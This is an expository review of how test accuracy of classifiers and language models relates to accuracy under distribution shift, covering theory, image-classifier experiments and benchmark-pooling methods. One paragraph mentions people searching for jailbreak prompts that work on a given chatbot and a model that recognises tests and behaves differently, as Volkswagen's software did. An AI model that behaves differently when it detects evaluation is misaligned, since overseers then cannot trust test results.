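A *linear classifier* multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and chooses a class by the sign of the total. For inputs of the positive class, the total follows a bell curve, so accuracy depends only on how many standard deviations the curve's centre is above zero. That number is the probit of the accuracy. The shift multiplies the centre by α and the standard deviation by γ, so it multiplies the probit by α/γ. The random step also moves the centre, by an amount that depends on how closely the step's direction matches that of the weights. When there are many features, two independent directions are almost always close to perpendicular, so the step has little effect.

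Theorem 1 makes this exact. If the random direction is independent of the classifier, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

|Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) − (α/γ) Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy)| ≤ (β/γσ) √(2 ln(2/δ) / d)

The OOD probit is about α/γ times the ID probit, and the error shrinks as the number of features grows. The researchers' simulation used 100,000 features, with α = 0.7, β = 0.5, γ = 1 and σ of about 0.032. Setting δ to 5% gives a maximum error of 0.14 on the probit scale, so a classifier with 95% ID accuracy should have an OOD accuracy between about 84.5% and 90%. With only 1,000 features and the other values unchanged, the range would be 42% to 99%, which is too wide to be useful.

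Ignoring the error term, a ratio α/γ of 0.7 gives these conversions:

| ID accuracy | ID probit | × 0.7 | OOD accuracy | Drop in points | Errors multiply by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.84 | 0.59 | 72.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 1.15 | 87.5% | 7.5 | 2.5 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 1.63 | 94.8% | 4.2 | 5.2 |

Neither of the simplest translation factors would work here. An evaluator who saw only the first model might take OOD accuracy to be 90% of ID accuracy, which predicts about 89% for the third model. Subtracting a constant 7.8 points gives 91%. The constant gap would seem to hold on the second model, where it is off by only 0.3 points, but it is off by more than three points on the third. A multiplier for error rates does worst, since the right multiplier rises from 1.4 to 5.2. An error multiplier taken from weaker models will understate a model's errors more as its test score improves.

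The straight line also depends on the kind of model. If the 95% classifier is changed to guess at random on half of all inputs, its ID accuracy falls to 72.5% and its OOD accuracy to about 69%, but the line predicts an OOD accuracy of 66%. Miller and colleagues note that mixing in random answers this way produces a straight line when accuracies are plotted as ordinary percentages, but a curve on the probit scale.

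### Three ways to break the line

Theorem 1 requires the direction of the shift to be independent of the classifier. If someone who knows the classifier chooses the direction, even a tiny shift can greatly reduce its accuracy. Miller and colleagues picked one classifier from their simulation and moved directly against its weights, with a step only 3% as long as the random one. By their formula, this lowers the classifier's OOD probit by 0.47, whereas a full-length step in a random direction typically changes it by about 0.05. A classifier with 95% ID accuracy would fall to 75% OOD instead of 87.5%. A full-length step against its weights would make almost every answer wrong.

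Safety tests are especially likely to violate this assumption. People who want harmful answers from a chatbot try many prompts until they find some that work on that chatbot, and then share them. The harmful requests a model receives therefore depend on its weaknesses. A low failure rate on a fixed list of attack prompts, written before anyone had access to the model, is weak evidence of how it will respond to prompts that people find by searching. Independence can also fail when a system detects which setting it is in and behaves differently, as Volkswagen's software did and as a model that recognises tests might. Even well-meaning users violate it slightly if they stop giving a model the tasks it does badly.

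The second departure comes from *pretraining*, the first round of training on a large, broad dataset. If that dataset contains information about the shift, the model is no longer independent of the shift. Miller and colleagues simulated this by adding 50 or 100 examples from a third source that resembled the shifted setting. OOD accuracy improved and ID accuracy got worse. For each amount of extra data, the classifiers fell roughly on a separate line, though the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Similarly, two language models with the same test score may have seen very different amounts of material like their future users' requests, and the score can't show which saw more.

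Finally, the linear relationship fails when the shift alters the *covariance*, which describes how much each feature varies and how features vary together. Theorem 1 assumes equal noise in every feature. Miller and colleagues also simulated data with a few quiet features (noise variance 1/200) and many noisy ones (variance 1/2). The shift adds a variance of 1/8 to every feature. This makes the noise's standard deviation about five times as large for a classifier that uses only quiet features, but just 12% larger for one that uses only noisy features. If both classifiers have 90% ID accuracy, the first falls to about 60% and the second to about 87%. The researchers checked this explanation on real photographs, and noise with the same covariance as the photographs gave a much straighter line than equal noise everywhere.

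The line can also slope downward, so that classifiers with better ID accuracy have worse OOD accuracy. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trace this to wrong labels in the training data. A classifier can memorise these labels by putting weight on features irrelevant to the task, with little loss of ID accuracy. If deployment then shifts those features against the classifier's weights, many answers that were only narrowly right become wrong. The researchers prove a minimum error rate for such cases, which rises with the number of irrelevant features the classifier uses. In their simulations, larger training sets always raised ID accuracy but lowered OOD accuracy when some labels were wrong, because a larger set contains more wrong labels to memorise.

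### Models that make the same mistakes

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, derive the linear trend from the similarity between models, whereas Miller and colleagues derive it from assumptions about the data. They call a set of models *ordered* if each model correctly classifies every example that the weaker ones do. Real models come close to this. Among 66 models tested on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the chance that the weaker of two models was right and the stronger wrong was below 9% for every pair, and below 5% for 76% of pairs. Mania and Sra prove that if models are ordered and the shift is not too large, their accuracies before and after the shift must fall near a line.

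Both conditions are necessary. If three models score 60%, 70% and 80% in the first setting and make mistakes independently, a shift no larger than the one between ImageNet and its rebuilt version can change their scores to 64.6%, 57.3% and 82.6%, which puts the middle model last. The middle model is then 16.3 points away from the line through the other two, whereas it could be at most 5.5 points away if the models were ordered. Ordering alone isn't enough either, since under a larger shift three ordered models with the same starting scores can end up at 50%, 90% and 90%.

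An evaluator can check the ordering before release, because it depends only on graded answers from the test. If a new model fails many questions that weaker models get right, a line fitted to those weaker models will poorly predict the new model's performance in deployment.

### Which causes the two settings share

*Transportability* is a theory of when the results of an experiment on one population apply to another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, give the example of a medical trial in Los Angeles whose results doctors want to use in New York, where people are older. The analyst draws a diagram of what causes what, then marks each variable that may come about differently in the two cities. Leaving a variable unmarked amounts to assuming that the same mechanism produces it in both. If only age has a mark, the effect of the treatment at any given age is the same in both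 cities, and the analyst only has to reweight the results by New York's ages:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

Here y is the outcome, do(x) means the experimenter imposes treatment x, z is the age group, and the star marks New York. In an AI evaluation, x is the model, y is its success or failure, and z is the kind of user or request. The formula then multiplies the test success rate for each kind by that kind's share in deployment and adds the results, which is the same weighted sum that gives the prevalence of unsafe answers.

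Suppose a coding assistant solves 90% of problems from experienced programmers and 60% of problems from beginners. In the test, 80% of the problems come from experienced programmers, so the score is 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 60 = 84%. In deployment only 30% do, so the expected score is 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 60 = 69%.

This calculation is valid only under certain conditions. Mohri's lecture slides on machine learning give two for reweighting individual inputs. Every deployment input must be one that could have appeared in the test, and its correct answer must be the same in both settings. Reweighting whole groups also requires that beginners in deployment bring problems as hard as the ones beginners brought in the test. The test also needs enough cases from each group. If only 10 of its problems came from beginners, the standard error of the 60% figure would be about 15 points, and the final estimate's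 would be about 11 points.

Reweighting fails if the recorded group is only a proxy for the group that affects success. Suppose the company knows which requests include code but not which users are experienced programmers. Success still depends on experience, not on whether a request includes code. In the test, 90% of the requests with code came from experienced programmers, but in deployment only 35% do, because beginners have learned to paste in their code. Among requests without code, 10% come from experienced programmers in both settings.

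| Requests | Share of test | Success in test | Share of deployment | Success in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With code | 87.5% | 87% | 80% | 70.5% |
| Without code | 12.5% | 63% | 20% | 63% |
| All | 100% | 84% | 100% | 69% |

Reweighting by code gives 0.8 × 87 + 0.2 × 63 = 82%, but the true figure is 69%. The adjustment removes only two of the 15 points of error, and it may leave the company more confident in a wrong number.

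Pearl and Bareinboim use language skill as a proxy for age. If New Yorkers' language skills differ from those of people in Los Angeles because New Yorkers are older, the trial results need adjusting. If people in both cities are the same age and New Yorkers learned languages earlier, the results apply unchanged, and reweighting by skill would introduce an error. Without measuring age, both explanations fit the same data, so an analyst needs outside knowledge of the two cities to choose between them.

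If the treatment also changes the mix, the weights must be the shares that hold *after* the treatment, P*(z | do(x)). A developer who weights a new model's test results by last month's traffic assumes that the new model won't change what people ask for, but a better coding assistant might well attract harder problems.

Pearl and Bareinboim also discuss *surrogate endpoints*, measurements such as cholesterol that stand in for an outcome like heart disease because they are cheaper to measure. Once doctors accept a surrogate, drug makers look for ways to change it directly. Results from the original trial can still apply if each cholesterol level carries the same risk of heart disease as before and only the drug's effect on cholesterol has changed. Similarly, training a model for a benchmark can raise its score without improving the work the score stands in for.

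In the diagram, a change like that is marked on the outcome itself. The same mark applies when a model behaves differently because it has recognised a test. If the size of that difference is unknown, the evaluator can't use reweighting to carry test results over to deployment and has to measure the outcome there.

### Assumptions that need checking

Theory can rule out some ways of converting one score into the other. If the Gaussian model holds, for instance, no constant ratio or gap can be right for every classifier. Theory can't establish that a chatbot and its users meet the assumptions, though. The chapter on distribution shift in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, describes the purpose of such theory as making assumptions explicit rather than guaranteeing predictions for any new setting.

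Developers can check some assumptions without grading answers from deployment. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of classifiers give the same answer in each setting. In its experiments, these agreement rates fell on a line exactly when the accuracies did. *Theory of Agreement-on-the-Line in Linear Models and Gaussian Data* (Baek, Raghunathan and Kolter, 2025) proves a version of this for linear classifiers, in which agreement rates must deviate from their line if accuracies do. The method is harder to apply to chatbots because their answers can mean the same thing in different words.

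Independence between the shift and the model is harder to check before release, because attackers and users respond to the model only once they have it. Miller and colleagues also concede that their theory can't predict which real shifts will produce a line. Researchers have to find out by running many models in both settings and comparing the results.

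## Experiments on classifiers: where the line holds and where it fails

Researchers can train hundreds of image classifiers, score each one in two settings and see whether the first score predicts the second. This kind of research began with a worry that, after years of being compared on the same few test sets, computer-vision models might have become good at those particular pictures without getting much better at recognising objects. In 2018 and 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues checked this by rebuilding two well-known test sets, CIFAR-10 (small pictures in ten classes, such as cats and trucks) and ImageNet (photographs in a thousand classes). They followed the original procedures as closely as they could to collect new pictures, then ran existing models on them.

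The models scored lower on the new pictures but ranked in nearly the same order. If years of reuse had spoiled the old tests, the top models' scores should have dropped the most, but they didn't. The new pictures were harder for the models, but Miller and colleagues note that people do about equally well on both versions.

### One line for thousands of models

Miller and colleagues examined how far this regularity extends beyond rebuilt tests. They trained more than 3,000 models, ranging from modern neural networks to old methods such as nearest neighbours, which labels a picture by finding the most similar training pictures. In the main experiments, they trained each model only on in-distribution (ID) data, then measured its accuracy on held-out data from the same source and on out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They plotted the two accuracies against each other on the probit scale and fitted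 a straight line.

| Second setting | What changes | Models | R² of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.2 | Rebuilt test set | 1,060 | 0.997 |
| ImageNet-V2 | Rebuilt test set | 219 | 0.996 |
| CINIC-10 | Pictures from another collection | 949 | 0.991 |
| CIFAR-10-C, fog | Artificial fog over the pictures | 790 | 0.990 |
| FMoW | Satellite images from later years | 162 | 0.984 |
| iWildCam, pretrained models | Wildlife cameras in new places | 66 | 0.881 |
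| iWildCam, models trained from scratch | Wildlife cameras in new places | 63 | 0.536 |

The satellite result is the most impressive of these because the shift wasn't designed for an experiment. The training images date from 2002 to 2013 and the OOD images from 2016 to 2018. The OOD score was the accuracy in the region of the world where the model did worst, so the line can hold for worst-case accuracy as well as average accuracy.

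R² doesn't measure the size of the error in percentage points. Suppose a set of models averages about 60% OOD, and about two-thirds of them score between 40% and 77%. For a model near 60%, the typical error is about 2.4 points if R² is 0.984 and about 13 points if R² is 0.536. R² is also higher when the models' scores are more spread out, even if the error is the same. With the same 2.4-point error, R² would be only 0.60 if two-thirds of the models scored between about 56% and 64%. A buyer choosing among the best few models is comparing scores in a similarly narrow range.

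The line hardly moved when the researchers changed how they trained the models. For CIFAR-10 and its second rebuilt test, they varied model size and training algorithm, scored networks after every pass through the training data, and trained on random subsets of between 1% and 80% of the data. R² was 0.99 each time. With more data or longer training, models moved along the same line. An evaluator could therefore fit the line to partly trained models that took little compute, then use it to predict how a model that took much more would score in the second setting. Fitting the line still requires graded examples from that setting.

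### Models above the line

A model can beat the line's prediction. Rohan Taori and colleagues had earlier named the difference *effective robustness*:

effective robustness = actual OOD accuracy − OOD accuracy predicted by the line

The line is fitted to models trained only on the ID training data. Suppose it predicts that a model with 90% ID accuracy will score 70% on the shifted test set, and the model scores 76%. The model's effective robustness is then 6 points, and an evaluator who relied on the line would underestimate its accuracy by that amount.

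Pretraining on other data can produce such errors, but doesn't always. Miller and colleagues took networks pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them, or trained them further, on each task. On the rebuilt CIFAR-10 tests and the satellite images, these networks scored higher in both settings and stayed on the old line. On the wildlife photographs they followed a different line. The researchers conjecture that ImageNet shows objects from many angles, which helps with cameras in new places but is of little use for satellite images, which are all taken from directly overhead. Changing the strength of the penalty on large weights during fine-tuning also changed the trend on the wildlife photographs.

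Networks trained only on ImageNet, not on CIFAR-10, had a smaller drop in accuracy from the old test to the rebuilt one. Part of the usual drop therefore seems to come from training on the in-distribution data itself. Another study, cited by Miller and colleagues, tracked pretrained models during fine-tuning and found that they gained accuracy but lost effective robustness. Two versions of the same model can thus need different conversions from test scores to deployment scores, depending on how much they were fine-tuned.

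### Tissue slides, noise and reversed lines

The worst failure came from Camelyon17, a data set of microscope images of tissue from breast-cancer patients, where the classifier has to decide whether each patch contains a tumour. Models with 95% ID accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from a new hospital. The hospitals stained and scanned their slides differently. Miller and colleagues averaged each model over ten training runs, but the results still varied widely. Pretraining on ImageNet didn't tighten the relationship between ID accuracy and accuracy at the new hospital. Strong data augmentation (training on randomly altered copies of the images) reduced the variation but didn't remove it.

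Some of the scatter may come from the test itself. Patches from one slide resemble each other, so ten thousand of them contain much less information than ten thousand unrelated pictures. A CIFAR-10 experiment simulated this with many near-copies of a few pictures. Near-copies in the test set increased the OOD scatter much more than near-copies in the training set did. If that also explains the hospital result, a test with tissue from more patients would give a steadier figure.

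Even simple random noise can disrupt the line. R² fell to 0.44 when the researchers added Gaussian noise of equal strength to every part of the CIFAR-10 test pictures, but it was 0.93 when the noise had the same covariance as the pictures. For the models near 60% in the earlier example, the typical error would be about 14 points in the first case and about 5 in the second. The result fits the theory that a change in covariance disrupts the line. However, the theory doesn't explain why every type of corruption gave a straighter line on ImageNet than on CIFAR-10, which the researchers left for future work.

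In other cases the line slopes downward. Damien Teney and colleagues reported in 2023 that some real data sets show this inverse correlation when researchers test a more diverse set of models than usual. Sanyal and colleagues deliberately produced the same pattern using wrong training labels and irrelevant features. When the line slopes downward, a company that chooses the model with the best test score gets one of the worst models for its new setting.

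### Shortcuts that keep working in the test

The line can also reverse when models rely on *spurious correlations*, patterns that help them answer correctly in their training data but mislead them elsewhere. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a set of chest X-rays in which many patients with a collapsed lung already had a chest tube, which doctors insert after the diagnosis. A model trained on those X-rays had learned to use the tube as a cue. A model that relies on the tube could miss patients who have not yet been diagnosed.

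Models that rely more on shortcuts like this should have higher ID accuracy and lower OOD accuracy, yet on most benchmarks the two rise together along a line. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most benchmarks change the data in ways that leave the shortcuts working. They derive conditions that a shift must meet to expose a model's reliance on shortcuts, and show that the line disappears when those conditions hold. An earlier paper by Salaudeen et al., *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, gives two such cases, one where the shortcut reverses in the new setting and one where its signal becomes weak enough compared with the noise.

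In a hypothetical example, classifier A looks only at the lungs and is right 80% of the time everywhere. Classifier B also looks for the tube and is right 90% of the time at the hospital where it was trained. At another hospital that takes most of its X-rays after treatment, B is right 88% of the time, so it still beats A. In an emergency department where nobody has a tube yet, B drops to 65% while A stays at 80%. A benchmark built from the two hospitals would show that the model with higher accuracy at one also has higher accuracy at the other, but it would miss B's drop in the emergency department.

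The researchers audited data sets from DomainBed and WILDS, two widely used suites for testing models under distribution shift, and found that most showed the line. They call these benchmarks *misspecified*, meaning unsuited to measuring whether a model resists shortcuts. According to Stanford HAI, they advise developers to prefer benchmarks without the line and to be wary of averaging results over several data sets.

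That advice is good for finding out whether a model uses shortcuts, but weaker for predicting how the model will do in a particular deployment, because some shortcuts still work there. A test designed to break every shortcut could mislead a hospital whose patients and equipment resemble those in the training data. The audit also cannot show how common harmful shifts are in real use, because researchers did not choose the data sets to represent the places where people deploy classifiers.

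### What an average can hide

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for harmful shifts inside benchmarks that show a rising line overall. Their method, OODSelect, starts with hundreds or thousands of models trained on the same ID data. For every OOD example, it records which models got it right. An optimiser then searches for a set of about S examples on which accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with ID accuracy, by minimising

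corr(ID accuracy, accuracy on the chosen examples) + λ(S − number chosen)²

The second term keeps the set close to the desired size, and λ controls how strictly. The researchers ran the search for many values of S. They treated a correlation of −0.3 or lower as a real reversal, and the table gives the largest set that met that threshold on each data set. The ordinary correlation is Pearson's, computed on the probit scale, and the rank correlation uses only the order of the models.

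| Data set | Correlation on all OOD examples | Largest reversed set | Correlation on that set | Rank correlation on that set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 0.85 | 55,000 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Online comments | 0.98 | 25,000 (47%) | −0.96 | −0.73 |
| Tumour slides, one hospital | 0.99 | 35,000 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tumour slides, another hospital | 0.80 | 60,000 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
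| Objects from four collections (VLCS) | 0.95 | 800 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Wildlife cameras | 0.89 | 1,500 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Sketches of objects (PACS) | 0.81 | 250 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

The chest X-rays give the clearest result. The models were trained on four collections of X-rays and tested OOD on a fifth, labelling each X-ray as normal or abnormal. On a subset of 40,000 X-rays, 56% of the total, the rank correlation was −0.98, so the models ranked in almost exactly the reverse order. Better models can still score higher overall if they gain enough on the remaining X-rays. For example, if a better model does 2 points worse on the 56% and 6 points better on the rest, its overall accuracy rises by about 1.5 points.

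In MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, co-author Marzyeh Ghassemi says that the best model on average could be the worst for 6% to 75% of the new data. The upper end of that range is too strong as a general description. At 55,000 X-rays the correlation is only moderately negative, so the best model could easily be middling. For the sketches and one of the two hospitals, the rank correlation on the largest set is positive, so a few unusual models probably account for the negative figure in the other column. The researchers report that rank correlations leave their conclusions unchanged, which is true of the X-rays but not of every row. Salaudeen and colleagues wrote in the preprint that the line is "often" an artefact of averaging, but in the conference abstract they wrote "can be", which fits the table better.

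The 2021 experiment showed no clear line on tumour slides, but with 944 models, Salaudeen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.99 at one unseen hospital and 0.80 at another. The rank correlations over all the slides were lower, at 0.81 and 0.48. A few very poor models can produce a high ordinary correlation by scoring badly in both settings, even if the in-distribution score is a poor guide to how the others rank.

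### Can a chosen subset prove anything?

One objection to OODSelect is that it searches for examples that break the line, and with enough examples and models such a search is likely to find some. It collects examples that weaker models get right and stronger ones get wrong. There would be none to find if stronger models got right everything that weaker models did, but Mania and Sra found that real models only come close to that.

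Salaudeen and colleagues' best answer is that they chose the examples with one group of models and measured the correlation on another. They used 60% of the models for the search, 20% to choose settings and the last 20% for the final figures. A set of examples that reflected only the random errors of particular models would not reverse the order of new ones. On the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups came from different families of architecture, so it doesn't depend on one network design. It could still depend on the training data, which all the models shared, but that would be expected if the models had learned a shortcut from the data.

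The experiments also rule out some mundane explanations. Random sets of the same size kept the strong positive correlation. Sets of the most often misclassified examples mostly gave correlations near zero at small sizes, so OODSelect isn't just collecting hard or mislabelled cases. It also didn't produce the X-ray result by picking mostly healthy or mostly ill patients, since 39% of the X-rays it chose had no abnormality, compared with 38% overall. Choosing the images that a separate model rated least like the training data did not find the sets where the correlation reversed.

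The evidence that the sets are coherent, meaning that a doctor could recognise what their members share, is weaker. Sets of different sizes overlapped more than random ones would, but running the same search on the same table of right and wrong answers should return overlapping sets whether or not the examples have anything meaningful in common. For the X-rays, the researchers checked patient records. A label for less common conditions of the lining of the lungs applied to 68% of the chosen cases and 61% of all cases, and sex, race and the presence of medical devices also differed significantly. With tens of thousands of X-rays, however, even small differences are statistically significant. More usefully, the researchers found that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with these lung-lining conditions or an enlarged heart or central chest. For the photographs, they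 asked AI models to describe what distinguished the chosen pictures and got suggestions such as frost and motion blur, but they concede that this method didn't give consistent results.

Results on the held-out models show that the reversal is a real regularity, at least for the X-rays, but they don't establish that a hospital could identify the affected patients in advance. OODSelect can't do this, because it needs the correct answers from the new setting. How much the hidden reversal matters depends on how the hospital uses the model. If the hospital cares only about total errors and its patients resemble those in the OOD test, the average is the right figure and the rising line is a fair guide to it. If the mix of patients shifts towards the reversed set, or if errors in that set are especially dangerous, the model with the best average could be the wrong choice.

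The reversal disappeared for vision-language models, which learn from pictures paired with text and classified the same images without any training on the ID data. Their accuracy on the ID data and on the reversed sets rose together, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers warn against reading this as resistance to shortcuts, because both groups of images may be unfamiliar to these models, or both may have been in their training data. At the least, the result means that whether a set is reversed depends on the combination of training data and test, so a reversed set found with one kind of model may not be reversed for another.

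### Predicting accuracy without the answers

Every method so far needs correct answers from the new setting, at least for some models. *Agreement-on-the-Line* describes a method that works without them. Knowing that accuracies follow a line helps with choosing a model but doesn't give the line's position. The method estimates that position from how often pairs of models give the same answer, which can be counted on unlabelled data. For neural networks, the line through the agreement rates had nearly the same slope and intercept as the line through the accuracies.

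Suppose one pair of models agrees on 85% of ID examples and 70% of OOD examples, and another pair agrees on 93% and 80%. On the probit scale, the line through these points has a slope of 0.72 and an intercept of −0.22. For a model with 90% ID accuracy, which is a probit of 1.28, the line gives an OOD probit of 0.70, or an accuracy of about 76%. In practice, the evaluator would use many pairs and could check whether their agreement rates fall on a line before trusting the estimate.

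*ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with nine others that need no OOD labels, using 1,444 trained models and 29 OOD data sets. For each data set, it measured the rank correlation between a method's predictions and the models' true accuracies, and counted the method as effective if the correlation exceeded 0.7. The table shows three of the ten methods. The confidence method finds a cut-off for how sure a model is of its answers, and predicts that the model's accuracy on new data will equal the share of its answers above that cut-off. The label-mix method compares the mix of answers a model gives on the new data with the mix of true labels in the ID data.

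| OOD data set | Agreement | Confidence | Label mix | Effective methods out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C (artificial corruption) | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 9 |
| ImageNet-V2 (rebuilt test) | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.36 | 5 |
| FMoW (later satellite images) | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.68 | 4 |
| iWildCam (new wildlife cameras) | 0.51 | 0.67 | 0.19 | 0 |
| Camelyon17 (new hospital) | −0.64 | 0.30 | 0.80 | 2 |
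| CheXpert (chest X-rays, ill women) | −0.53 | 0.05 | −0.79 | 1 |

Agreement between models works almost perfectly on the shifts that researchers had used most often to test such methods, but it ranks the models in reverse order on the two medical shifts. Models that share a shortcut make the same mistakes, so they may agree most where they are least accurate. Yu and colleagues give an example from CelebA, a collection of face photographs. Most blond people in the training data are women, so models label blond men as not blond with high confidence, and methods based on confidence fail there too.

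The researchers checked whether small groups are inherently hard to predict by applying five of the methods to single object classes in a data set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Average rank correlations were between 0.64 and 0.79, so the problem seems to be shortcuts rather than group size. The X-ray figures deserve less weight than their size suggests, because the 30 models came from only six combinations of architecture and pretraining, and the test had 661 X-rays.

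No method worked on every dataset. The label-mix method was the best of the ten on the tumour slides, but its rank correlation on a set of bird photographs was −0.96, meaning it ranked the models in nearly reverse order. Earlier studies often reported figures above 0.95, but some of them compared only models with the same architecture, which is an easier task. Without labels, an evaluator has no sure way to tell which kind of shift a deployment will bring, and therefore which method to use. Grading even a few hundred deployment examples would usually be safer.

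Rank correlations also don't measure how far off an estimate is in percentage points. *ALSA* (2025) presents a newer method that estimates accuracy directly. Its average error stayed below 10% on every data set tested, while the methods it was compared with exceeded 10% on at least one. That is an improvement, but an error near 10 points would be almost as large as the accuracy drop from ImageNet to its rebuilt version.

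A company might instead have software flag any input that looks unlike the training data and send it to a person. ID accuracy is a poor guide to how well that will work. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested detectors of unfamiliar inputs on 56 image classifiers. Detection tended to improve with accuracy up to about 76%, the score of a standard network (rank correlation 0.38). Above that level, the two were almost unrelated (−0.08).

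### From one new data set to the next

Most developers can't test a model in its real deployment, so they test it on an unfamiliar data set and hope the result carries over to other unfamiliar data. Experiments on shortcuts give some reason to doubt that it will. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (2024) compared the results of training methods meant to prevent shortcuts across several benchmarks, using accuracy on the worst-served group. Results on two popular benchmarks, one with birds and one with faces, were only mildly correlated. Methods that did well on the bird benchmark tended to do badly on a third, NICO++.

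Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, asked the same question about language models used as classifiers. The task was to read two sentences and judge whether the first implies the second. They fine-tuned seven models from two families, OPT and OLMo2, on up to 128 examples from one of two data sets, then tested them on seven others. The largest models of each family, trained on the data set called SNLI, had similar ID scores and very different OOD ones:

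| Test set | OPT 30B | OLMo2 32B |
|---|---|---|
| SNLI (ID) | 96.1% | 98.0% |
| MNLI | 86.0% | 84.1% |
| SciTail | 76.8% | 60.7% |
| PAWS | 49.7% | 69.6% |

Guessing would score 50%. OPT scored 16 points higher than OLMo2 on SciTail but 20 points lower on PAWS, so someone who tested on only one of them would pick the worse model for the other.

A good model tends to do well on everything, which can make two test sets look more closely related than they are. To remove that effect, the researchers scored each model at many points during fine-tuning and predicted each OOD score from the ID score at the same point. They then took the *residual*, the actual score minus the prediction, and correlated the residuals from each pair of OOD test sets. A positive correlation would mean that when a model beats its prediction on one set, it tends to do so on the other. They found no consistent pattern.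 The same pair of test sets could have a positive correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models were no more consistent than smaller ones.

This doesn't contradict the accuracy-on-the-line results, because the calculation removes whatever ID accuracy can predict and tests whether effective robustness on one data set carries over to another. Some of the inconsistency may also be noise. OPT's scores on PAWS stayed near 50% at every size, and random variation from guessing can't correlate reliably with anything. Boglioni and colleagues studied a single task, and they couldn't determine from their checks whether OPT and OLMo2 had seen the test sets during pretraining.

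## Language-model benchmarks as predictors of one another

One benchmark is useful for predicting another because good models tend to do well on everything, a tendency that Boglioni and colleagues removed from their comparison. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compares how pairs of benchmarks rank the models tested on both, and reports a median rank correlation of 0.73. Benchmarks on different subjects agree almost as well as those on the same subject.

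A correlation of 0.73 still leaves a large error in individual predictions. Suppose models' scores on a test typically differ from their average by 20 points, so that predicting the average for every model gives a typical error of 20 points. If we treat 0.73 as an ordinary correlation, also using the models' scores on another test reduces the typical error to 20 × √(1 − 0.73²), or about 14 points.

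As with image classifiers, benchmark scores correlate more strongly when the models tested vary widely in ability. Epoch AI notes that some benchmarks have results for models as far apart as GPT-2 XL, released in 2019, and Claude Opus 4.5, released in 2025. Agreement is probably weaker among the models a buyer would compare.

### From a table of scores to one number per model

Researchers combine many tests by making a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark. They then look for a few hidden quantities, called *factors*, that can reproduce the table. In this invented example, the last two columns show each percentage p as log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)).

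| Model | Easy test | Hard test | Easy test (log-odds) | Hard test (log-odds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | 1.8% | 0 | −4 |
| Q | 88% | 12% | 2 | −2 |
| R | 95% | 27% | 3 | −1 |
| S | 99.3% | 73% | 5 | 1 |

The gap between the tests ranges from 26 to 76 percentage points but is always 4 in log-odds, so one number per model and that gap are enough to calculate all eight scores. A new model that gets 88% on the easy test should get 12% on the hard one. An easy test predicts badly near its ceiling because a few chance errors could produce the four-point difference between R and S on the easy test, yet they are 46 points apart on the hard one.

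Real tables never fit this neatly. *Principal component analysis* finds the weighted sum of the columns that captures the most variation, then a second sum, uncorrelated with the first, that captures the most of what remains. If a large number of tests correlated with each other at 0.73, the first component would capture about 73% of the variation. Knowing a model's score on that component would cut the typical error in the earlier example from 20 points to about 10. More tests of the same kind wouldn't reduce the error much further, because the remaining variation is specific to each test.

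### A common scale for 38 benchmarks

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single factor to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Their formula is

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is the benchmark's slope, and σ turns log-odds back into a percentage. This is the curve from item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. In the invented table, both tests could have a slope of 2, with difficulties of 1 and 3, and Q would have a capability of 2.

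Most models have scores on only some of the benchmarks, but two benchmarks can be compared through the models that have scores on both. A computer adjusts every C, D and α together until the formula matches the known scores as closely as possible. Only differences on the scale have meaning, so the researchers set WinoGrande's difficulty to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4's capability is 1.60 and GPT-5's is 2.65.

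In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed that a few components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. Within some families of models, those components rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Ho and colleagues assume no relation to computing power, so they can include models whose developers do not disclose it.

The formula was tested on scores it hadn't seen by splitting the data into ten parts and predicting each part from the other nine. R² was 0.86, and the root mean squared error was about 10 percentage points, compared with about 27 for predicting the overall average every time. Some of that accuracy comes from knowing which benchmarks are hard. Within single benchmarks, R² was lower, even though the formula had been fitted to those scores. It averaged 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81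 for those with more than 40.

Pooled benchmarks seem to be better predictors than single ones. The pooled capability scores were tested against *time horizons*, a separate measure based on how long people take to do the tasks that an AI can complete at a given success rate. The pooled scores predicted time horizons with an R² of 0.85, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data to compare was 0.62.

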